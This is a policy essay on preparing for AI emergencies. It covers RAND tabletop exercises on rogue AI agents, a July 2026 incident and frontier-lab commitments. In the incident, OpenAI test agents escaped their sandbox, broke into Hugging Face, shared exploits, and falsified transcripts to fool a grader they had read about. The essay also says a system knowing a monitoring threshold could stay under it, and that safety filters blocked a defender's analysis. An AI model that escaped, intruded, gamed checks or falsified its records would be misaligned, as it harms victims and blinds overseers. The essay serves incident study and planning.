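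It may be easier to ask for these powers in AI than in banking. A request to rescue the banks could have started a run on them, because a bank can fail when people expect it to. Discussing how to shut down an AI system does not make the system more dangerous. Companies might rush to finish a model before a law took effect, and their share prices might fall, but neither is as bad as causing the disaster the powers are meant to prevent. The other obstacle of 2008, a legislature that does not yet believe in the danger, applies fully to AI.

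Chatham House also recommends that governments set up networks of technical experts and private channels between leaders in advance. Some of its examples, however, grew out of crises. Moscow and Washington created their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, and teams that form across borders during an emergency can become permanent afterwards. A government without such a network might therefore still be able to build one after the first AI crisis, provided that crisis is small enough to learn from. Experts who already know each other, as they did during the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, can get around slow diplomacy from the start of a crisis.

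### A checklist for the next February 2020

Some people in AI policy have proposed a "February 2020 checklist", named after the last weeks before COVID-19 became every government's main concern. It is meant for research and advocacy groups as well as officials. Each group would choose up to three crises that could suddenly make AI the most important political issue, write down what it would do in each, and revise the list twice a year. It would then work backwards to identify the draft laws and government contacts it would need before a crisis began.

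The idea assumes that officials in an emergency turn to proposals they already know. Events in 2008 support this. The options that Treasury and Fed staff discussed on the night of 17 September came largely from the April memo, and Paulson chose the one he had preferred in April, despite the weaknesses listed in the memo. A group with the readiest proposal may likewise win the argument even if the proposal is wrong. If criminals used a freely downloadable model in a wave of computer break-ins, for example, a ready-made ban on such models might pass within weeks and do nothing about more capable systems inside the frontier developers.

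A useful checklist would therefore record how long each measure takes to work, what it cannot do, and what to try if it fails. Whoever writes it should also have someone test the slowest step. For a policy of inspecting data centres, that might mean counting the qualified inspectors, as the Treasury could have counted securities.

### Powers that a government would lack

None of the three main proposals in the US Congress to regulate frontier AI had become law by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The three are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing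 an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

These provisions are a rough guide to what federal officials lack clear authority to do now. If a developer's own staff warned that a new system was dangerous, officials would have no dedicated law under which to stop its release, send in evaluators or slow the next training run. They could try to stretch an older statute, as the Treasury did for the money market funds, but the courts might not agree. Otherwise they would depend on what the company was required to report and what it had promised to do. Requiring approval before release would not be enough by itself, because a system might become dangerous while only its developer was using it.

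The Treasury also got the nine banks to take its money in October 2008, though it had no power to compel them. It offered all of them the same attractive terms on the same day, so none had to fear looking weaker than its rivals. Officials who wanted frontier developers to pause could copy that approach, since each company's main fear would be falling behind the others. But the banks badly needed the money, and they had dealt with federal supervisors for decades. The economist Alan Blinder, who discussed Swagel's paper when it appeared, said that some banks had taken the money against their will. AI companies have no supervisor with comparable influence over them, and they need less from the government.

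Even a new law might come too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, longer than the twelve months that Cotra expects between automated AI research and superintelligence. The 2008 law also created a new office, but the Treasury had capital ready for the banks ten days after the vote because it borrowed staff from across the government and because bank regulators already knew the firms. Congress could help an AI regulator start as quickly by letting the Commerce Department use the most urgent powers at once, with staff from its existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation, while the permanent body was being set up.

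## An attacker nobody can name: RAND's exercises and the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in

In an AI emergency, officials could have all the legal powers they need but not know whom to use them against. The US Treasury had the opposite problem in 2008, when it knew which firms were in trouble but lacked legal powers. RAND, an American research organisation, ran exercises in 2025 on the problem of an unidentified attacker, using an invented cyberattack. In July 2026 two companies faced a milder version of that problem. One did not know who had broken into its systems, and the other did not know that its own AI agents had done it.

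### One attack, several suspects

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of "Robot Insurgency", a tabletop exercise that RAND held over two months from spring 2025. Each run took two hours and had 11 to 14 players, who needed no preparation. They played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

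In the first of two turns, a cyberattack had struck robots, drones, self-driving vehicles and the systems that control water and power. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries were reporting similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later, a briefer told the players that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had since spread through computer systems around the world, were taking over factories, and had not communicated with anyone.

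The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent a Chinese attack elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the cause was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would have to work with China at once to lock down networks before the agents spread. The first and third responses conflict, because the government could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

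Not knowing who was responsible gave the players a reason to wait, but not knowing whether another attack was coming made them favour aggressive action.

They also looked for "no-regret" options, meaning measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of military and critical systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Such measures could still do harm. Cutting off the wrong data centre, for example, could disrupt a hospital. The players asked for better estimates of the harm their emergency measures would do.

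### What the players found missing

Smith and colleagues drew up a list of seven capabilities that the players wanted and did not have:

- Shutting down selected machines, in cooperation with the companies that make and run them.
- Analysing an unfamiliar AI system quickly, tracing its origin or owner, and telling an accident from an attack.
- Deterring other states from taking advantage of the crisis.
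- Counterattacking the rogue agents.
- Communicating over channels that the agents had not compromised.
- Switching finance, food supply and health care to backup systems.
- Talking privately to China about a rogue AI.

The players also wanted plans for messages to the public, rapid international cooperation, the shutdown of vulnerable infrastructure, continued work on AI for cyberdefence during an attack, and rules of engagement for a kind of opponent the country had never faced. Some players thought the government might ask citizens to destroy suspect machines, but others replied that the country might need those machines to recover.

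Some of these items are ordinary preparations that a government can make now, such as setting up a private channel to Beijing or buying secure telephones, and both would be useful in other crises. But for the counterattack, players suggested everything from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, and nobody knew what would work. A confident written plan for it would probably be one of Lee Clarke's fantasy documents. Shutting down private companies' machines is more realistic, but officials would first need the legal power to do it.

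The players pointed out that most people who could analyse an unfamiliar AI system work for AI companies, so the government might need their help to identify the attacker. That would be awkward if the attacker were one of the companies' own systems.

### A pandemic and a national champion

RAND has since used the same two-turn method for other emergencies. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), another report from the series, describes ten runs of a scenario called "Viral Uplift", with 119 participants in all. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Participants disagreed about whether AI merely made biological attacks easier or changed the threat completely, and about whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people likely to misuse them. They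 gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. Early warning would also help against a natural pandemic, so it is a safer investment than measures that depend on knowing the culprit.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe designed them with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals used a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for a wave of cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download.

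Knowing the source of an attack helps a government only if it can then influence somebody. The officials in these exercises knew which model the criminals were using, and they still had trouble responding. They had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. Their government had also publicly backed and funded that developer, so acting against it meant admitting a mistake. Once the downloadable model appeared, controlling the first developer was no longer enough.

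The officials asked for thresholds agreed in advance, a review of how exposed critical systems were, and their own experts to evaluate AI models. They also wanted rules on what developers must tell governments, and international arrangements that could start quickly. They found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings.

### What exercises cannot show

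The groups' wanting something doesn't show that it would help. Smith and colleagues recognise this, and suggest giving later groups a working method of attribution to see whether they respond better. The ten groups' agreement on surveillance also doesn't show that it is the best investment, because they all faced the same invented virus.

The players also differed from a real cabinet. Of the 50 people in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third run had one government participant and nine junior analysts. All 50 players were attending an exercise in a series about artificial general intelligence, so they had reason to suspect a rogue AI from the start. A real cabinet might take much longer to consider that possibility.

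In the second turn, the briefer told the players who was responsible, whereas real officials might get a probability from agencies that disagreed with each other. The rogue agents could do only what RAND had written for them. The exercises are therefore good for finding questions that officials cannot answer, but they are poor evidence about how an AI system or a rival government would behave.

### How two companies traced the same intruder

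In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test was scored. The responders did not know most of this at the time. The table shows how their knowledge changed, according to OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

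| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI. Staff trace the activity to the hacking test and decide that the test can continue. |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over a system in its research environment, and takes it offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents are active inside Hugging Face's systems. |
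| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unidentified AI agent system and says it has told the police. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the test. |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence and find that it matches. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

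Each company had only part of the evidence. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its intruder had stolen them. During its own investigation, it had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company had identified the intruder alone, but they did so within hours of discussing the details.

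Accounts differ on how much credit OpenAI deserves for noticing the break-in. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, citing sources who spoke to Reuters, reports that the company did not know what had happened until Hugging Face published its post. The technical report helps reconcile the two accounts. OpenAI had noticed its agents misbehaving more than three weeks earlier, but it connected them with Hugging Face only four days after Hugging Face's announcement.

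By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It had reported the crime without knowing who was responsible, and the attacker turned out to be OpenAI's models. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

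Hugging Face could carry out most of its response without knowing who was responsible. It closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials, much like the no-regret measures in RAND's exercise. Identifying the source mattered more for ending the danger to everyone else, because only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source, and on 19 July they were still taking unauthorised actions on OpenAI's own systems.

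It was also an unusually easy case. OpenAI had records of what its agents had done, already dealt with the victim as a customer, and was willing to come forward, which a hostile government would not have been. Nobody had died, so people could wait for the evidence. Waiting would have been much harder after 26 deaths in Los Angeles.

Even though both companies cooperated, the facts took weeks to settle. On 29 July Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had published a 23-page account and that OpenAI was promising to publish more "in the coming weeks". The next day, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face corrected what it had published about the involvement of outside organisations. If officials had already acted against the wrong organisation, a correction would have helped little.

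### Whether anyone used a plan

OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan before July. Its account of the initial response describes a "whole-of-company response", with outside lawyers, security specialists and regular reports to executives, but does not mention using the plan. OpenAI intends to improve the plan. It is adding a procedure for AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, with severity levels at which staff must raise the alarm. The procedure will also specify which teams take part and who decides to stop a test, isolate a system, notify victims or restart work.

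Those additions would have been useful on 27 June. The staff on call found the right activity and traced it to the right test, but they wrongly let the test continue. A team inside OpenAI had also seen agents communicating with each other in late May, yet in early July the leaders in charge of incident response still did not realise that this was happening or why it mattered. OpenAI had some of the knowledge it needed but had not settled who was responsible for acting on it.

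The staff deserve some sympathy, because strange behaviour is normal in a test of hacking ability and nobody could stop every odd run. But OpenAI says "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. For the same reason, the European officials had asked for thresholds agreed in advance. RAND published their request four days after the decision to continue.

Hugging Face does not describe following a written plan either, but a monitoring system it had built before the attack first exposed the break-in. The system used AI to sort important warnings from routine ones. When the company then asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, it had not foreseen that their safety filters would block the requests. The filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded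 events in hours instead of days.

Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and test such a model before an incident. An exercise could have revealed the problem with little effort if the players had to submit real attack records to an AI, rather than just say they would ask one for help. The filters may also have helped the company, because it did not yet know which model had attacked it and could otherwise have asked that same model to investigate.

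### Three months in Australia

The Australian case went less well. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and that the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

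Hugging Face had detected the intruder itself, so when OpenAI's staff called, it could check their evidence against its own within hours. The Australian government seems to have depended on someone else to tell it that anything had happened. A government that does not know about an attack cannot begin to ask who was responsible, and it loses the chance to look for related attacks while the evidence is fresh.

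Outsiders have found several other cases. In September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, discovered that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and apparently probed the site for weaknesses in May. OpenAI had already disclosed part of this activity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties made them public. OpenAI employees reportedly learned that their AI was responsible for one of these, which affected the software repository RubyGems, after an AI safety group, the Nightingale Collective, found the activity.

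Wiedermann-Moeller thinks catching the May activity could have prevented the July attack. That is possible, but neither the researchers nor OpenAI found evidence connecting the two. The 27 June alert is better evidence of a missed opportunity, because OpenAI's staff saw it.

### What developers have to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that large developers must also send the office regular summaries of any catastrophic risks from models they use internally. That duty is important because an unreleased research model carried out most of the July attack.

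California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A break-in that hurt nobody can easily fall outside the act's definition of a reportable incident, which mostly requires a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

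Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, says the governor should have accepted his earlier, broader bill. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A year later, about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the Commission gained the power to fine developers that fail to do so. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers two days to make a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The act applies to models on the European market, so it is uncertain whether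 it covered the unreleased model, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, was also involved.

Reporting deadlines do little to speed up detection. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, and the European code's deadline begins when the developer learns that its model was involved. If OpenAI had never linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, neither deadline would have begun. A duty to monitor internal tests and keep usable records would therefore help more than a shorter deadline. Neither set of rules requires the developer to tell the victim, although other laws, such as data protection laws, may.

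California's reports are also of limited use to anyone outside the government. They are exempt from public-records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an annual anonymised summary. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, the summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Some secrecy is sensible, because criminals could use a full report to repeat an attack, but planners at other companies need more than a yearly summary. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies and says California must ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so a gap in California's definition could spread.

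### Whether incidents can become doctrine

AI developers have a growing record of incidents to learn from. In May 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, documented 44 cases in which agents at major companies had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to Fried and Sabin (*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026), OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September and introduced a new internal process for reporting them.

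The published records of earlier incidents have already helped with attribution. When outside experts examined the activity from May, Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne said it matched the known behaviour of OpenAI's agents "to a tee". Such matches will need care in future, since an attacker could imitate a known AI system's habits to put the blame on its developer.

Explaining why an incident happened takes more than a record of it. METR wants companies to log incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers could run the models, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for the origins of the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months and suggests publishing narrower findings first.

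The investigation of the July attack fell well short of that. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days they spent at OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra, whose account of the AI critical period appears earlier, now works at METR, as does Hjalmar Wijk. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They agreed with OpenAI to examine seven questions about what the agents did and why. Their scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned remedies and the origins of the behaviour in training. The investigators could not run the main model. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they could say that it had done so.

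OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice when their data proved incomplete. They write that each return visit substantially deepened their understanding, so a report based on two days of investigation would have been a poor basis for doctrine.

At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsified entries that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler falsifications. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any. Future investigators should at least have a model from another developer check the results.

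American air-accident investigators are in a much stronger position because they work for a federal agency that decides what to examine, can subpoena evidence and writes its own report. They can also look for the same fault in other aircraft of the same type. Nobody can yet look for a shared fault across AI companies. But METR's report in May drew on confidential information from four developers, which shows that rivals will sometimes cooperate with an investigator they trust.

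The incidents are therefore starting to provide the experience needed to write doctrine, but hardly anyone has written any. OpenAI has changed its own procedures, but no one can make its competitors adopt or teach them. Somebody would also have to check that companies carry out the lessons, which the British government failed to do after Exercise Cygnus. Planners could also focus too narrowly on preventing a repeat of July 2026. Just as Britain prepared for another influenza pandemic, AI companies could become very good at catching agents that cheat on hacking tests but miss a more capable system that behaves differently.

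### An opponent that can read the plan

The July attack is a real example of AI systems responding to a published safeguard. Some agents had read a research paper about the hacking test and concluded that an automated grader would check their transcripts for signs of cheating. They put a lot of effort into ways of falsifying the transcripts. The grader did not work that way, but reading the paper still changed the agents' behaviour, and this damaged evidence that human investigators later needed.

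An AI system may have learned a plan during training, long before it had any reason to resist, whereas a human enemy has to obtain it. Every copy of the system would then have the plan. Keeping the plan out of the training data helps only until an agent with internet access looks it up.

Unlike a general facing an enemy, developers can show a model the plan and watch what it does, thousands of times if necessary. They could also train one copy of the model with documents about the plan and another without them, then compare the two. In July the agents often wrote in their reasoning that they meant to deceive the grader, and they showed little interest in hiding those thoughts. Planners cannot count on this openness continuing. A more capable system might also recognise the experiment and behave well until it was over.

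The agents were not much like a natural hazard either. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but by 8 July its agents had found another way onto the internet. They also shared what they learned, so one agent's discovery was soon available to hundreds.

In another respect, though, the comparison with a hazard is useful, because the agents were not at war with anyone. An estimated 30% to 40% of the test's tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, and agents given impossible tasks were especially likely to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI could remove that cause by checking the tasks, just as a town can clear dry brush before the fire season. Planners facing a hostile army can rarely remove its reason for attacking so easily.

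Planners can ask whether each measure in a plan would still work if the AI system had read the plan. Cutting the power to a data centre would still work, as long as the system could not reach the switch or move elsewhere first. A rule that staff will investigate after ten suspicious actions could fail, because a system that knew the rule could stop at nine.

New plans made during a crisis may be just as exposed. Eisenhower's advice to throw out the old plan and begin again assumes that the enemy is not listening as the new one is made. If agents have entered the response team's messaging network, they can read each decision as the team makes it. Only one of RAND's four groups raised the possibility that the agents had compromised ordinary communications.

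## Plans that are also promises: Anthropic's pledge to pause

An AI system that can read a plan may be able to get around it, which is a good reason to keep some plans secret, but other plans have to be public to work. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure once a stated danger threshold is reached, and it can influence rival companies and governments only if they know about it and believe it. In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, made the best-known such commitment in AI, promising to stop building more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, mainly because it could not make its rivals stop too.

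### What Anthropic promised

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs, and listed the protections each level required. Level 3, for example, included models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic would have to guard these well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them. The policy's central promise was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the company's ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures.

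To make sure that it would stop in time, Anthropic planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods). It aimed to design the tests to give warning while the dangerous level was still about a sixfold increase away. If a test gave a warning and the protections were not ready, the company would pause training while staff worked out whether the alarm was real. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the pause as perhaps the "most notable aspect" of a policy Anthropic was adopting "unilaterally".

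In 2023 Anthropic measured the danger of its models against a world without other advanced AI, so it did not accept competition as an excuse for risk. It wrote in a footnote that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe.

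### How the promise changed

The exception grew in the second version of the policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But under a footnote, Anthropic might "decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In the governance commitments, the promise about finances was replaced by one to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses.

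Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks all frontier developers should do. The second list contains the more demanding measures, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The change is especially important for the threshold nearest to the start of an AI critical period. Under the 2025 policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a documented case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 raised the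 threshold to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Version 3.0 only recommends to the industry that a developer reaching this threshold make a strong argument that its systems are safe. Anthropic itself commits at that point to ambitious security research, complete records of its critical AI development, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and a report reviewed by an outside expert.

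Anthropic replaced the pause with a roadmap of safety targets, which it described as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It also promised to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and its reasons for going ahead. It kept its existing protections. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests had not shown clearly how risky its models were. Claude passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results were not enough to prove that it was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Governments had acted slowly. One company might also be unable to provide some of the protections future models would need.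 RAND, for instance, had called its highest standard for guarding a model's weights "currently not possible".

Anthropic gives competition as the main reason in the policy. It argued that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments had not seemed to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

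### Why a promise is harder to throw away

Eisenhower could tell planners to throw out their plans because those plans were for their own use. A general who drops a plan of attack for a better one loses little, since nobody outside the army was relying on it. Anthropic's policy was partly a plan of this kind, and roughly as Eisenhower's maxim predicts, the company gave up the plan but kept much of what the planning had produced. It had built filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons, made one official responsible for the policy, and learned how little its tests could prove. Eleven other companies had adopted similar policies, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on them.

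The policy was also a promise to outsiders, and a promise loses much of its value when it is abandoned. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have credibly signaled that the company thought the danger was serious. A report of unacceptable risk is much less persuasive when the company releases the model anyway. They also fear that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

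Critics objected as much to the broken trust as to the new rules. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked how far Anthropic had broken its promises. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers cite the February decision as well. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should have done. But the statement suggests that the company lost credibility with some of the people the promise was meant to reassure.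 Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes the AI safety community as a group that Anthropic "once counted as its closest ally".

Williams and Freund defend the change, with reservations. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it is better for the company to admit this than to keep a promise it would not honour. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive measures or a pause. Any if-then commitment has this serious flaw when the party that made it also judges whether the condition has been met.

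### Whether ignorance excuses the change

People who make a promise about an unfamiliar technology will get some of it wrong, and holding them to every word could make everyone less safe. Anthropic admitted this in 2023, when it compared its policy to "building the airplane while flying it" and expected to rewrite its guesses about the higher safety levels. It is reasonable to change a promise to reflect something its makers have since learned.

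Some of Anthropic's reasons pass this test. It learned only through experience that its tests could leave a model's danger undecided for months, which was a good reason to change the thresholds. It had also hoped that by the time models became very dangerous, governments would see the danger and help, which had not happened by early 2026. But Anthropic had already considered in 2023 that careless rivals might keep going, and had written that this was no excuse. The company also acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused and others raced on, "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise because of a forecast.

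Revising the promise early gives outsiders time to adjust before they depend on it in an emergency. But a promise to pause is useful mainly because keeping it will require sacrifice, so the expected sacrifice alone is a weak reason to drop it.

Military alliances have the same problem. In the 1950s NATO planned to answer a major Soviet attack with massive nuclear strikes. As Soviet weapons improved, some Europeans doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris. In 1967 NATO adopted a strategy that gave it more ways to respond to an attack, but its members kept their treaty promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The treaty had always let each member choose what action to take, so the allies could change their plans without breaking it. Anthropic did nearly the reverse, keeping most of its existing protections but giving up the promise.

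Allies also make promises credible by making them hard to escape. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling discussed the small American garrison in West Berlin, which could not have stopped the Soviet army. It mattered because the United States could hardly have stayed out of a war that began with the deaths of its soldiers. Anthropic's 2023 promise to keep enough money for a pause was a small step in this direction, though a contract that let an outside body halt training would have gone much further.

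The comparison with NATO is a little unfair to Anthropic, however, because NATO's members promised to fight together, and their combined strength made the promise worth keeping. A company that pauses alone might achieve very little even if it keeps its word.

### How long a leader can pause alone

Suppose the leading developer is L months ahead of its nearest rival and stops building more capable models for P months, while the rival continues at its usual speed. If P is less than L, the leader resumes L − P months ahead. If P is greater than L, the rival catches up after L months and is P − L months ahead when the pause ends. The most dangerous model may then belong to a company that has done less to make it safe.

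Greenblatt (2025) imagines a leading company with two to nine months to spend this way in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. The table compares pauses of several lengths with both ends of that range, counting a month as 30 days.

| Length of a complete pause | Position after starting 2 months ahead | Position after starting 9 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 1.5 months ahead | about 8.5 months ahead |
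| 60 days | level | 7 months ahead |
| 90 days | 1 month behind | 6 months ahead |
| 12 months | 10 months behind | 3 months behind |

The example assumes that rivals learn nothing from the leader. If they depend on copying its work, its pause will slow them too. A rival slowed to half its usual speed during the pause takes four months to close a two-month gap. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones because the Chinese companies depend on copying them, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

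The leading developers now seem very close. On 28 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in a ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. By 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second. The ranking does not measure a lead in months, and it covers only released models. The companies' unreleased models could be further apart, and Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones. Even so, Google lost first place within three weeks, which makes the low end of Greenblatt's range look more realistic than the high end.

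Even nine months might not be enough. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that making a superintelligent system share human values would probably take more than a year, even with help from expert-level AI. If he is right, a pause would need to last longer than any lead Greenblatt gives a company, so no company could solve the problem by pausing on its own.

A solo pause could still be worthwhile as a warning. If it persuaded a government to make everyone stop, it would matter much less that the leader had lost its lead. Clymer, whose plan for the imaginary company Magma could end in a solo pause, gave the same reason.

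Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy follows the logic of the example. Anthropic promises to delay as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model above the new research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so P will not exceed L. Anthropic also promises to delay if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Neither promise applies to a close race in which one competitor is careless, and the recent rankings suggest that the race is close.

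### Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants the law to provide the authority that the company lacks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of frontier development. Under the speed limit, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in its own AI research.

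A law that applied to every leading developer would remove most of the problem in the example, because nobody loses their place if everyone waits equally long. But American law would not bind Chinese companies, so the leader's margin over them would still matter.

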